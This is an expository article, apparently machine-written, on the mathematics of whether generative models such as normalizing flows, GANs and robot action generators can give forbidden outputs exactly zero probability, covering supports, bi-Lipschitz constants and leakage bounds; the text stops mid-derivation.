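# Which Generative Models Can Give Forbidden Outputs Zero Probability

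## What it means to give a region zero probability

A generative model is a program that trains on many examples of some kind of data, such as images, sentences or robot movements, and then produces new data of that kind. Most generative models involve chance, so running one twice on the same request can give two different outputs. Each model therefore defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce. A developer who wants to prevent certain outputs can require that they be rare or, more strictly, that their total probability be exactly zero. More training can often make them rare. Whether a model can give them zero probability depends on its mathematical form, and some popular forms rule it out.

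The difference between zero and a very small probability matters in robotics. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) studies robot controllers that take in camera images and an instruction and turn random noise into a movement. Some movements would push the arm through a table or bend a joint past its limit. For each physical state, Soh and Lim divide the possible actions into a safe set and a forbidden set, and define the "hallucination probability" as the chance that the controller draws a forbidden one. If that chance is one in a million, a fleet of robots that makes a million movements a day will draw one forbidden action a day on average.

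The forbidden region is the set of unwanted outputs. A model's leakage is the probability it places on that region, and exact exclusion means that the leakage is zero.

### A generator in one dimension

A generator g turns a random input z, called the latent, into an output g(z). The model draws z from a base distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve, or its counterpart in many dimensions). The resulting distribution of outputs is called the pushforward of the base distribution through g. The probability that an output lies in a region B is the probability that the base distribution gives to the set of latents that g sends into B. This set is written g⁻¹(B), so P(g(Z) ∈ B) = P(Z ∈ g⁻¹(B)), where Z is a latent drawn from the base distribution.

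If a generator squares a single Gaussian latent z with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forbidden region is the interval from −2 to −1, the leakage is exactly zero because no real number has a negative square. If the forbidden region is instead the interval from 9 to 16, latents between 3 and 4 or between −4 and −3 produce forbidden outputs. The leakage is then 0.0026, or about one draw in 380. If the region runs from 100 to 121, the latents responsible lie 10 to 11 units from 0, and the leakage is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. At a billion ideal Gaussian draws a second, it would take two million years, on average, to get one such output.

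Real generators differ from this one mostly in size. The latent may have thousands of coordinates, and the generator also takes a prompt or a camera image as input. Each prompt has its own pushforward, so a model can give a region zero probability for one prompt and positive probability for another. Some diffusion models inject fresh noise at many steps. Soh and Lim treat all of that noise as one long latent, so the same description applies to these models.

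### Density, support and some words from topology

A probability density is probability per unit of volume. Adding it up (integrating it) over a region gives the region's probability, just as adding up population density over a district gives the number of people who live there. In both cases, the total at any single point is zero.

A set is open, like a disc without its rim, if every point in it has some space on all sides that is also in the set. A set is closed if it contains its own edge, like a disc with its rim. Every nonempty open set has positive volume, and for continuous outputs the forbidden regions of interest contain such a set.

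The support of a distribution is, roughly, the part of space where its probability is found. For paint sprayed at a wall, that is the painted patch and its edge. Formally, the support is the smallest closed set with probability one. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) shows why the set must be closed. A Gaussian on the line still gives probability one to what remains after any single point is removed. No point belongs to all of these punctured lines, so without the restriction to closed sets, the "smallest set" would be empty. With it, the Gaussian's support is the whole line. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that is easier to use in proofs, in which a point belongs to the support if every open set around it has positive probability. In ordinary space the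 two definitions agree.

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two points. Pulling a rubber band evenly to three times its length gives a constant of 3. Squaring has no finite constant on the whole real line, because 100 and 101 end up 201 apart, and this gap grows without limit for larger pairs of consecutive numbers.

A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map onto its target whose inverse is also continuous, like kneading a lump of clay without tearing it or sticking parts of it together. Squaring is not a homeomorphism on the real line because it sends both −2 and 2 to 4. The exponential function is one, since it maps the whole line onto the positive numbers and the logarithm maps them back. But Cornish and colleagues point out that the exponential's bi-Lipschitz constant, the larger of the Lipschitz constants of a map and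 its inverse, is infinite. So a map can be invertible and still stretch some distances by arbitrarily large factors.

### Zero at a point, zero over a region, and too small to see

Saying that a model "gives zero" to something may mean any of three things. One is that the density is zero at a point, which is a very weak claim, as a second small generator shows. Let g take the cube root of the Gaussian number z. This map is a homeomorphism of the line, and its output density follows from the change-of-variables formula, which *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (Kelly, Piedras and colleagues, 2023) sets out for invertible models in general. The density at an output is the base density at its latent, divided by the factor by which the generator expands volume there. For the cube root, that factor grows without limit near z = 0, and the output density, 3x² times the bell curve's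 height at x³, drops to zero at x = 0. Yet every interval around that point has positive probability. For example, the outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 come from the latents between −0.001 and 0.001, which have probability 0.0008. Changing the value of a density at one point also doesn't change the probability of anything.

A model with a density gives zero probability to any region with zero volume, because integrating a density over zero volume gives zero. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) explains this in a short primer on measure theory. Single points have no volume, and neither do curves in a plane or smooth surfaces in space. Such a model therefore gives zero probability to every exact image, including each image in its training data and the one it has just produced.

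Every draw from a continuous distribution is an outcome that had probability zero. This is consistent with a total probability of one because probabilities add only over outcomes that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a continuum has too many outcomes to number this way. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an endless series of fair coin tosses. Each particular endless sequence has probability zero, but all of them together have probability one, so summing the zeros would lead to the false conclusion that one equals zero.

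A model with a density over continuous outputs automatically gives zero probability to any set without volume, so excluding a forbidden set is an added requirement only when the set has volume. Rounding changes little, because an image file with 256 brightness levels per pixel represents a small box of continuous values. Forbidding even one file therefore means forbidding a region with volume.

According to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), variational autoencoders, normalizing flows, energy-based models and continuous autoregressive models all construct a density over the full output space. A model with a density gives zero probability to any set with no volume. This is a problem when the allowed outputs themselves form a thin surface, as when a simulated particle system must conserve energy exactly, because the model then puts all its probability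 in the forbidden region. Developers can avoid this by allowing a tolerance. The constraint sets in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) include the particle trajectories that obey a conservation law to within a stated tolerance, which thickens the surface into a region with volume.

Some generators have no density. If the input follows a bell curve centered at 0, and g replaces every negative number by 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, the output is exactly 0 with probability one half. A smooth generator that turns 100 random numbers into a million pixel values also has no density, because all its outputs lie in a set of zero volume. For such models, a forbidden point or surface can have positive probability even though its volume is zero, so one has to check how the generator maps inputs to outputs.

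A test that produces no forbidden outputs is evidence that a model's leakage is small, but it can't show that the leakage is zero. In the squaring example, outputs between 100 and 121 have positive probability, but no feasible experiment will produce one. Less extreme cases are fairly common. If a model leaks with probability one in a billion, a tester who draws a million samples will see no forbidden outputs 99.9 percent of the time.

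### Why text is different

For text, a single output can have positive probability. Du and colleagues define a language model as a distribution over all finite strings from a fixed alphabet. The probability of a string is the probability of its first symbol, times the probability of each later symbol given those before it, times the probability of stopping after the last. The strings can be numbered in a list, so the probability of any set of them is the sum of their individual probabilities. A forbidden set therefore has probability zero exactly when every string in it does, and a single string with positive probability makes the leakage positive.

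Du and colleagues describe a toy language model that gives some strings a probability of exactly zero. It writes only the letters a and b. At the start, and after each a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes b. After a b it can only write b again, so it never finishes a string that contains one. The string "aa" therefore has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049, while every finite string that contains a b has probability exactly zero. The model still writes b often, because two thirds of the probability goes to infinite sequences that contain it and only a third to finite strings. Du and colleagues say that probability "leaks" to infinite sequences, which is different from leakage into a forbidden region. They also prove that language models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture, finish with probability one. Those models normally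 choose each token through a softmax, whose probabilities are always positive, so a zero like the toy model's doesn't arise there by itself.

### A lemma on open regions

For continuous outputs, one small result turns the question about probability into a question about the generator's reach.

Lemma. Let the generator g be continuous, let S be the support of the base distribution, and let U be an open region of outputs. Then U has probability zero exactly when g maps no latent in S into U.

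To prove this, let V be the set of all latents that g maps into U. By the definition of the pushforward, the probability of U equals the probability that the latent falls in V. The set V is open because if g(z) lies in U, then U also contains all points close enough to g(z), and by continuity g maps all latents close enough to z to such points. If some latent in S maps into U, then V is an open set containing a point of the support, so V has positive probability and U does too. If no latent in S maps into U, then V lies outside the support. In finite-dimensional space, the part outside the support has probability zero, so V and U both have probability zero.

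Cornish and colleagues prove an equivalent statement, that the support of the pushforward consists of the outputs of S and their edge points, and *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* contains a second proof. The edge points are not always outputs. For example, the arctangent of a Gaussian number is always less than π/2 but can be arbitrarily close to it, so π/2 belongs to the support. A forbidden region consisting of π/2 and everything above it therefore has probability zero, even though allowed outputs come arbitrarily close to it.

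The lemma requires both that the region be open and that the generator be continuous. In the squaring example, the single output 4 has probability zero even though the latents 2 and −2 both map to it, because a point isn't an open set. If someone alters the squaring generator so that z = 1 alone gives −5, the generator is no longer continuous, and the open interval from −6 to −4 has probability zero even though a latent maps into it.

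With a Gaussian base distribution, S is the whole latent space. Finding one latent that maps into U doesn't show how large the leakage is, but it proves that the leakage is positive, even if no one would draw that latent in the lifetime of the universe. An invertible, continuous generator that maps a Gaussian onto the whole output space therefore cannot exclude any open region. Restricting the base distribution can exclude more outputs. If the squaring generator receives only latents between −3 and 3, outputs above 9 have exactly zero probability.

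### This model, any model, or the model that training finds

If the question is whether one trained model with fixed parameters can exclude the region, the lemma applies directly. We can answer the question by finding a latent that the model maps into the region or by proving that none exists.

We can also ask whether any setting of an architecture's parameters excludes the region. A negative answer is much stronger here, since no amount of data or tuning can change it. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) contains such a result. If the base distribution has a continuous, strictly positive density on a connected space, no continuous map of that space to itself can produce a distribution whose support consists of two separate closed pieces, each with positive probability. A positive answer may have very little value, because a network with all its weights at zero can reduce to a constant function,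 as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) note in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. Such a generator excludes every region that doesn't contain its one output, but it is useless. Impossibility results for architectures that allow this therefore need a further condition. Soh and Lim require that the robot controller reach at least two separate groups of safe actions, such as passing a kitchen island on the left and on the right.

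Even if a useful parameter setting exists, training may not find it. Jiang and Haghtalab raise this difficulty for a related question, whether every output has some input that produces it. Requiring this property for all parameter settings is too strict because of degenerate cases such as zero weights, and showing that it holds for some settings reveals little about the trained model. They instead ask whether it holds for almost all settings, meaning all but a set of zero volume in parameter space. They argue that the optimizer, the data and the other ingredients of training make the final parameters effectively a random draw, which will hardly ever land in such a set. This argument is plausible for ordinary training by gradient descent, but much weaker when a developer fixes certain weights by hand, because the developer can deliberately choose parameters in that set.

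The training objective can conflict with giving forbidden outputs zero probability. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* considers a model that must fit its data by maximum likelihood while keeping a required share of its probability inside the allowed set. If that share is 100% and the data distribution places any probability on forbidden outputs, the loss becomes infinite, because the model gives zero density to outputs that occur in the data. If the data distribution already meets the constraint, the best solution would be to copy it exactly, but a trained model may still break the constraint because it has finite capacity and learns from a limited number of samples.

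## Invertible generators

A normalizing flow is a generative model whose generator is invertible. Each output comes from exactly one latent, and a program can compute that latent from the output. Invertibility lets developers calculate the density of any output exactly, which makes these models easy to train and to check. But flows built in the standard ways cannot give any open region of outputs zero probability.

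The density calculation uses the change-of-variables formula. If g is the generator and q is the density of the base distribution, the density p of an output x is

p(x) = q(g⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the inverse g⁻¹ at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the inverse changes small volumes near x. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain that a small patch must hold the same probability before and after the map, so density falls where g expands space and rises where g contracts it. If g doubles both coordinates of a point in the plane, areas grow fourfold. The density at the output (2, 0) is then a quarter of the Gaussian density at (1, 0), or 0.024.

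Papamakarios and colleagues require g and its inverse to be differentiable, so the determinant is never zero. A Gaussian density is never zero either, so p(x) is positive at every output. A more general argument, without derivatives or densities, gives the same conclusion for regions and shows which properties of the model are responsible.

### The full-support theorem

Theorem. Suppose that every nonempty open set of latents has positive probability, that the generator is continuous, and that every point of the output space comes from some latent. Then every nonempty open region of outputs has positive probability.

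This follows from the lemma on open regions, by which an open region U has probability zero only if no latent in the support of the base distribution maps into it. Here the support is the whole latent space, and every point of U comes from some latent.

The proof does not require the generator to be one-to-one. For example, the function z³ − 3z maps the real line onto itself, but the latents 0 and ±√3 all give the output 0. With a Gaussian latent, it still gives every interval positive probability. Having more than one latent per output can only add to the set of latents that the generator maps into U.

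Invertibility still matters because it's how the standard flows reach the whole output space. Their designers want to assign a density to any data point, so they make sure every point has a latent.

### Why the standard flows qualify

Coupling layers are the simplest case. In *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) describe a layer that splits the coordinates into two halves and leaves one half, b, unchanged. A neural network reads b and outputs a positive scale s and a shift t for each coordinate a in the other half, and the layer replaces a with a′ = sa + t. Because b is unchanged, running the same network on it again gives the same s and t, and a can be recovered as (a′ − t)/s. The network therefore doesn't have to be invertible. For example, if a = 2, s = 3 and t = −1, the layer gives 5, and (5 + 1)/3 gives back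 2. The recovery formula works for any b and a′, so the layer reaches every point of the space. Rotations or permutations between layers allow all the coordinates to be changed.

In residual flows, as Cornish and colleagues describe them, each layer instead takes an output x back to the latent z = x + h(x), where h is a neural network with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, and κ is less than 1. The formula gives every x a latent, but generating also requires every z to have exactly one x. To find that x, the model starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces it with z − h(x). Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most κ, so all guesses converge to the same solution. With κ = 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink that distance to less than a 37,000th of its original size. The generator is also continuous, because latents a distance δ apart give outputs at most δ/(1 − κ)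 apart.

A third kind of flow moves each latent through space for a fixed time and outputs the point where it ends up. A neural network sets the velocity at each place and moment. If the velocity field is Lipschitz, exactly one path passes through each point at each moment, and no path runs off to infinity within the fixed time. Reversing the velocities therefore takes any output back to its latent. *Point interpolation and distributional universality in flow-based generative models* (Álvarez-López, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that every map made this way is a homeomorphism with a finite bi-Lipschitz constant. Flow-matching models and the deterministic form of diffusion sampling also follow a velocity field.

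A stack of continuous layers that each reach the whole space is itself continuous and reaches the whole space. With a Gaussian base distribution, every such flow therefore gives positive probability to every open forbidden region, regardless of the flow's depth, training data or parameter values.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

The theorem does not cover every invertible generator. The easiest exception to build is a flow that ends with a bounded output layer, such as tanh, which turns any real number into one between −1 and 1. The generator is still continuous and one-to-one, but its outputs fill only an open box, and everything outside the box has probability exactly zero. This enforces a range for each coordinate, such as the limits of a robot's joint. It can't exclude an obstacle in the middle of the range, because the theorem still holds with the box as the output space.

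The Lipschitz condition on velocity fields matters for the same reason. The velocity field −x³ on the line is smooth but has no finite Lipschitz constant. If a point moves with this velocity for half a unit of time, a latent z ends at z/√(1 + z²), which always lies between −1 and 1, so outputs outside that range have probability zero. The path traced backwards from the output 2, for example, reaches infinity after an eighth of a unit of time, so no latent produces that output.

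A discontinuous generator can also give forbidden outputs zero probability. For example, a generator that leaves negative latents alone and adds 1 to all others produces nothing between 0 and 1. But it also fails to reach the whole line, so it doesn't show that continuity matters by itself. An example using the Cantor set does show this. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after one removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has length zero, so a Gaussian latent falls in it with probability zero, yet it contains as many points as the whole interval. A generator can match these points one-to-one with the outputs from 0 to 1, and all other latents one-to-one with all other outputs, which makes it a one-to-one map of the line onto itself. It can produce every number between 0 and 1, but its output falls in that interval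 with probability zero. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) separates three cases of this kind: no latent produces the outcome, some latents do but together have zero probability, or the latents that do have positive probability. The middle case can't happen for open regions when the generator is continuous and the latent is Gaussian.

The hardest example is a continuous, one-to-one generator that excludes a disc in the middle of the plane. Removing the disc leaves a hole, and no homeomorphism can turn a plane into a surface with a hole. But also removing a slit, a straight line from the edge of the disc out to infinity, makes the remaining region topologically a plane again, just as cutting through a paper ring turns it into a strip.

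An invertible generator can give a disc exactly zero probability. One simple example takes two independent Gaussian latents, z₁ and z₂, and places the output at a distance of 1 + exp(z₁) from the origin, in the direction 360° × Φ(z₂), where Φ(z₂) is the share of the bell curve's area to the left of z₂. The distance is always more than 1 and the angle is always strictly between 0° and 360°, so the outputs fill the whole plane except for the disc of radius 1 and a slit at angle 0°. The slit has no area, so excluding it removes no probability, and the output distribution is the same in every direction. About 1 percent of the outputs land in the margin band of width 0.1, which is the allowed region within 0.1 of the disc.

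However, the map greatly distorts distances near the slit. Two outputs at distance 2 from the origin, one degree above the slit and one degree below it, are 0.07 apart. Their latents are 5.5 apart, so the inverse stretches this distance about 80 times. For outputs a millionth of a degree either side of the slit, the factor is over 100 million. It has no upper limit, so the map's bi-Lipschitz constant is infinite.

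With a Gaussian latent of the same dimension as the output, any continuous one-to-one generator that excludes an open region must have an infinite bi-Lipschitz constant. Cornish and colleagues prove that a map of the whole latent space with a finite bi-Lipschitz constant has a closed set of outputs. Brouwer proved that a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension has an open set of outputs. The only nonempty set that is both closed and open in such a space is the space itself, so a continuous one-to-one map that also has a finite bi-Lipschitz constant can produce every output, and the full-support theorem applies.

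### Getting close to a target with the wrong shape

Cornish and colleagues also examine what happens as a flow approaches a target distribution that gives a region zero probability.

If a generator is a homeomorphism onto the whole output space, it can match the target's support exactly only if the supports of the base and target distributions are homeomorphic. The two supports must have the same number of separate pieces, the same holes and the same knots. A Gaussian base fails when the target has a gap or a hole. A base distribution spread over a ring could match a target with one hole, because the generator can bend and move the hole but can't remove it. The rule doesn't cover the slit map, which isn't onto. This map turns a Gaussian on the plane into a distribution whose support has a hole. Its outputs miss the slit, but the support includes the slit because a support is always closed.

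Their Theorem 2.1 covers approximation. If the base and target supports aren't homeomorphic, the output distributions of a sequence of generators can converge weakly to the target only if the generators' bi-Lipschitz constants go to infinity. Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded continuous function of the output approaches its average under the target. The choice of training objective hardly matters, because driving any of the standard losses to zero implies weak convergence.

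The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the constants stay below some bound M. Generators that share this bound can't become arbitrarily steep, so by a standard compactness theorem, a subsequence of them converges to a limiting generator. This limit also obeys the bound M and produces the target distribution exactly. But a map with a finite bi-Lipschitz constant is a homeomorphism onto its outputs and sends closed sets to closed sets, so the target's support would be homeomorphic to the base's, which contradicts the assumption that the two supports are not homeomorphic.

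The constant covers both the generator and its inverse, so it can be large even when the generator's slope is small. For example, Φ turns a Gaussian into a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its slope never exceeds 0.4, but its inverse stretches distances without limit near the ends. When the target comes in separate pieces, the generator itself must stretch distances. Coeurdoux, Dobigeon and Chainais (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Sampling with Langevin Dynamics in the Latent Space*, show that its derivatives must then become arbitrarily large somewhere. They trained a flow on data shaped like two separate crescents and found many samples in the space between the crescents.

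Real data may rarely have a perfectly empty gap. If the target's density is positive everywhere, however tiny in the gap, its support is the whole space, like a Gaussian's. A corollary by Cornish and colleagues shows that the bi-Lipschitz constant must still be large if the model is close to the target and the target is close to some distribution with a mismatched support. The corollary gives no minimum size for the constant at a given closeness, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate from it.

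### Ten layers and a hundred layers

Residual flows are a natural test, because their construction caps the bi-Lipschitz constant. With n layers, the constant is at most

max(1 + κ, 1/(1 − κ))ⁿ.

Cornish and colleagues trained such flows with 10 and 100 layers. On two sets of points in the plane whose shapes don't match a Gaussian's, the 10-layer flow visibly spread probability outside the data, and the 100-layer flow did better. They also measured the average log density that each model gave to held-out examples from five standard datasets with more dimensions. Higher is better, and one extra unit means the typical density is 2.7 times as high.

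| Dataset | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | −2.73 | 0.48 |
| GAS | 4.16 | 10.57 |
| HEPMASS | −20.68 | −16.67 |
| MINIBOONE | −14.2 | −11.16 |
| BSDS300 | 123.51 | 148.05 |

The deeper flows perform better on every dataset, and on three of them the researchers had to stop training while the flows were still improving. On POWER, the 100-layer flow trained for ten days on one graphics processor, while the 10-layer flow converged in about a day.

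These results fit the theorem but don't isolate its effect. The 100-layer flow also has about ten times as many parameters as the 10-layer flow, and the average log density doesn't distinguish probability that leaks outside the data region from probability that is badly spread inside it. The cap on the bi-Lipschitz constant is also fairly loose. The runs on the five datasets used κ = 0.9, which allows a factor of 10 per layer, so the 10-layer flow's constant could be as high as ten billion. Cornish and colleagues attribute the visible leakage to a small bi-Lipschitz constant. If they're right, the trained flow's constant must have been far below the cap.

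Better evidence comes from continuously indexed flows, the paper's own design, which add randomness at each layer and so are no longer single invertible maps. A 10-layer version with at most 4.5 percent more parameters than the plain 10-layer flow beat the 100-layer flow on all five datasets, so size alone doesn't explain the shallow flow's poor results. Neural spline flows, which have no fixed cap, gained much less from the added randomness.

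Adding layers allows a larger bi-Lipschitz constant but requires more computation. Moving κ closer to 1 also allows a larger constant, but it slows the convergence of the series that residual flows use to compute densities. Cornish and colleagues give an example where the variance of the usual random estimate of this series becomes infinite. A very large constant can also make a flow impossible to invert in ordinary computer arithmetic, and the densities computed from it are then unreliable. Limiting the constant to keep the arithmetic stable also limits how small the leakage can get.

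### Universal approximation

Many papers prove that flows are universal approximators. This may seem to contradict the full-support theorem, because if flows could represent any distribution, they could represent one that gives the forbidden region zero probability.

The results concern approximation. Draxler and colleagues call a family of models universal if, for every target, some sequence of models in the family converges to it. They compare this to fitting a parabola with a network that can only draw straight segments. Adding segments can make the error arbitrarily small, but no finite number of them matches the parabola exactly.

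A one-dimensional generator shows how this applies to leakage. Its forbidden region is the interval from −1 to 1. The generator multiplies latents between −1/L and 1/L by a large number L, and shifts all other latents outward just enough to keep the map continuous. This map is a homeomorphism of the line with bi-Lipschitz constant L, and its leakage is the probability that a Gaussian latent lies within 1/L of zero. The leakage is 0.16 for L = 5, 0.008 for L = 100, and 0.0000008 for L = 1,000,000, and it is above zero for every finite L. In the limit as L grows, the generator jumps from −1 to 1 at z = 0, which gives the forbidden region zero probability but makes the map discontinuous.

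Results showing that flows can represent distributions exactly assume that the target has no gaps. Papamakarios and colleagues show that a flow can turn any suitable base distribution into any suitable target, where "suitable" includes having positive density everywhere. In one dimension, their construction sends the latent at each percentile of the base to the output at the same percentile of the target. If the target had a gap with half its probability on each side, latents just below the 50th percentile would go to the left of the gap and those just above it to the right, so the map would have to jump. A proof in *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (2020) first replaces a target that has gaps with a nearby density that is positive on the whole line. The flow then matches the replacement, which has a small amount of probability in the gap.

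Whether such a theorem limits leakage depends on how it measures closeness. Schönlieb and Iske (2026) prove in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that, for any target density, maps with finite bi-Lipschitz constants can turn a Gaussian into something arbitrarily close to it in L¹ distance, the total area between the two densities. The constants may grow as the approximation improves. Half the L¹ distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one region. Since the target gives the forbidden region zero probability, the leakage can't exceed the total variation distance. Flows can therefore push leakage below any positive level.

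Closeness in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, gives no such assurance. If an interval is divided into thin, equal stripes that are alternately allowed and forbidden, a model that is uniform over the whole interval puts half its probability on forbidden stripes. Yet it is very close in Wasserstein distance to the uniform distribution on the allowed stripes, because no probability needs to move farther than the width of one stripe. Álvarez-López and colleagues study flows under both distances. They find that a broad class of velocity fields is universal for Wasserstein distance when the base distribution has a density and is confined to a bounded region. For total variation, the flow must also control how it changes volumes, and in two or more dimensions, fields that move each coordinate independently of the others aren't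 enough.

Draxler and colleagues prove that flows which change all volumes by the same factor aren't universal under the usual training loss. Such a flow has exactly as many density peaks as its base distribution, and when they trained one on data with two clusters, a thin bridge of high density remained between the clusters. *Autonomous-Flow-Based Generation* (2025) shows that maps from a single velocity field that doesn't change over time can't approximate every homeomorphism of a cube with two or more dimensions. In the talk abstract *Incremental Generation is Necessity and Sufficient for Universality in Flow-Based Modelling*, Kratsios reports that compositions of a limited number of such maps can approximate any orientation-preserving Lipschitz homeomorphism of the cube. Each map still covers the whole cube, so every open region inside it keeps some probability.

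### How much probability a region must receive

The full-support theorem shows only that the leakage is positive, but a Lipschitz constant for the generator gives a lower bound on it. Suppose the forbidden region contains a ball of radius r around an output c, and let z be a latent that produces c. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, every latent within r/L of z produces an output within r of c. The forbidden region therefore has at least the probability that the base distribution gives to the ball of radius r/L around z. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne et al., 2021) derives this bound for balls around the output of the latent 0, where the Gaussian density is highest, and the same reasoning applies to other latents.

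For example, a two-dimensional flow with L = 5 might map a latent z, 2 units from the origin, to the centre of a forbidden disc of radius 1. The latent disc around z has radius 1/5 = 0.2 and area 0.126. The Gaussian density at its centre is exp(−2)/(2π) = 0.0215. Multiplying the area by this density gives a leakage of at least 0.0027, or about one draw in 370. A developer can lower this minimum by training the flow to stretch more or to move z farther from the origin. Raising L to 50 lowers it a hundredfold, to 0.000027. Moving z to a distance of 6, with L still 5, lowers it to about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

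For a flow this is easy to compute, because inverting the generator at c gives z. We only need to know how much the generator stretches distances inside the small latent ball. The architecture's cap on this stretching is usually too loose to be useful. For a 10-layer residual flow with κ = 0.9, it allows L to be as large as ten billion, so the guaranteed leakage in the example would be below 10⁻²⁰.

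Vérine and colleagues point out that the bound also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. A latent ball of radius 0.2 around the origin has probability 0.02 in two dimensions. In seven dimensions, one for each joint of a common type of robot arm, the probability is about one in ten million, and in a hundred dimensions it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The true leakage may be far larger, since the bound leaves out all latents outside this small ball that produce forbidden outputs.

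## Continuous generators and gaps between allowed outputs

Many generators aren't invertible. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which learns to tell generated outputs from real data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress data into short codes, which are its latents, and its generator turns them back into data. Both kinds of generator can map many latents to the same output and can miss parts of the output space, so the full-support theorem doesn't cover them. They are still continuous, because their networks are chains of continuous operations.

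A continuous generator can give many regions zero probability. But if it has a Gaussian latent and produces outputs in two allowed groups, it must give nonzero probability to any region that separates them.

### What continuity permits

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. If the last layer of a generator applies a ReLU to the first output coordinate, the half-space where that coordinate is negative has probability exactly zero. This holds for any weights in the earlier layers, and a fixed rotation and shift after the ReLU can move the boundary to any other flat surface. The drawback is that every output that would have crossed the boundary now lies exactly on it. If the coordinate follows a standard Gaussian before the ReLU, half of all outputs end up there, so any margin band, however thin, contains at least half the probability.

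A continuous generator can also exclude a hole. For example, a generator can take two independent Gaussian latents, z₁ and z₂, and place the output at a distance of 1 + Φ(z₁) from the origin and an angle of 3z₂ radians, where Φ(z) is again the share of the bell curve's area to the left of z. The outputs fill a ring between the circles of radius 1 and 2, and the disc inside has probability zero. Angles that differ by a full turn give the same direction, so the ring has no slit, and all directions are equally likely to within about 2 percent. The slit map in the previous section excluded the same disc, but its bi-Lipschitz constant was infinite. The ring generator stretches distances by at most a factor of 6, and it has no inverse, so there is no inverse stretching to limit.

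In both examples, the allowed outputs form a single piece. A path can go around the disc without entering it. If the forbidden region is a barrier that no path can go around, it splits the allowed outputs into separate pieces.

### Why a barrier must leak

Soh and Lim describe a robot that must pass a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can go left or right, but a route between the two hits the island. If each output of the controller is a whole route, the safe outputs form two groups, and any gradual change from a left-hand route to a right-hand one passes through routes that collide with the island. They prove the following result for such cases, stated here for a Gaussian latent.

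Lemma. Suppose the generator is continuous, the forbidden region is open, and the allowed set contains two pieces, A and B, that no continuous path within the allowed set connects. If the generator sends at least one latent into A and at least one into B, its leakage is positive.

The proof uses a straight line in latent space from a latent whose output is in A to one whose output is in B. The generator maps this line to a continuous path of outputs from A to B. Any such path leaves the allowed set by assumption, so at least one latent on the line has a forbidden output. One such latent is enough to make the leakage positive, by the lemma on open regions. Soh and Lim call the set of all latents with forbidden outputs the "seam".

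As before, the forbidden region must be open, because a generator can cross a single forbidden point without leaking. The lemma requires continuity only in the latent, so a controller can go left for one camera image and right for another without leaking, as long as it keeps to one side for each image.

Whether a barrier exists can depend on what counts as one output. Soh and Lim point out that the safe movements often form a single piece when a controller outputs very small joint movements, but tend to split into separate groups when it outputs long stretches of movement at once. Even with small movements, an action halfway between two good ones may be safe but still lead to a dead end.

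Researchers first worked out this argument for GANs. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) argue that if a picture of a bird can't change continuously into a picture of a cat without passing through pictures that show neither, a continuous generator must either produce some pictures of neither animal or leave out part of the data. Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2020), in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data*, state a theorem that every continuous generative network leaks when the data lie on separate closed sets, such as pictures of badgers and pictures of zebras. The theorem needs the condition that Soh and Lim make explicit, because a network that produces only badger pictures never has to leave that set. Luzi and colleagues call the resulting error irreducible, and no single continuous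 network can bring it to zero, but a steeper network can make it smaller.

### How much must fall in the gap

To find a minimum size for the leakage, which the connectedness argument doesn't give, we need the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of latents has probability p, extending it by a distance r in every direction raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r). Here Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve's area to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A half-space grows to exactly this minimum. For example, a half-space with probability 0.5 grows to 0.54 when its boundary moves outward by 0.1.

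Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, carry this over from latents to outputs. Let A be any set of outputs, and let the generator have Lipschitz constant L. Latents within r/L of a latent that lands in A produce outputs within r of A. The outputs within r of A therefore have a total probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + r/L).

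Now suppose that there are two allowed sets a distance 2W apart, that everything else is forbidden, and that the generator gives each allowed set the same probability p. Two latents that land in different allowed sets have outputs at least 2W apart, so the latents themselves are at least 2W/L apart. If we extend both sets of latents by W/L, they still don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. Each extended set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L), so this number can be at most one half. That means Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L is at most 0, and p is at most Φ(−W/L). The leakage is 1 − 2p, which gives

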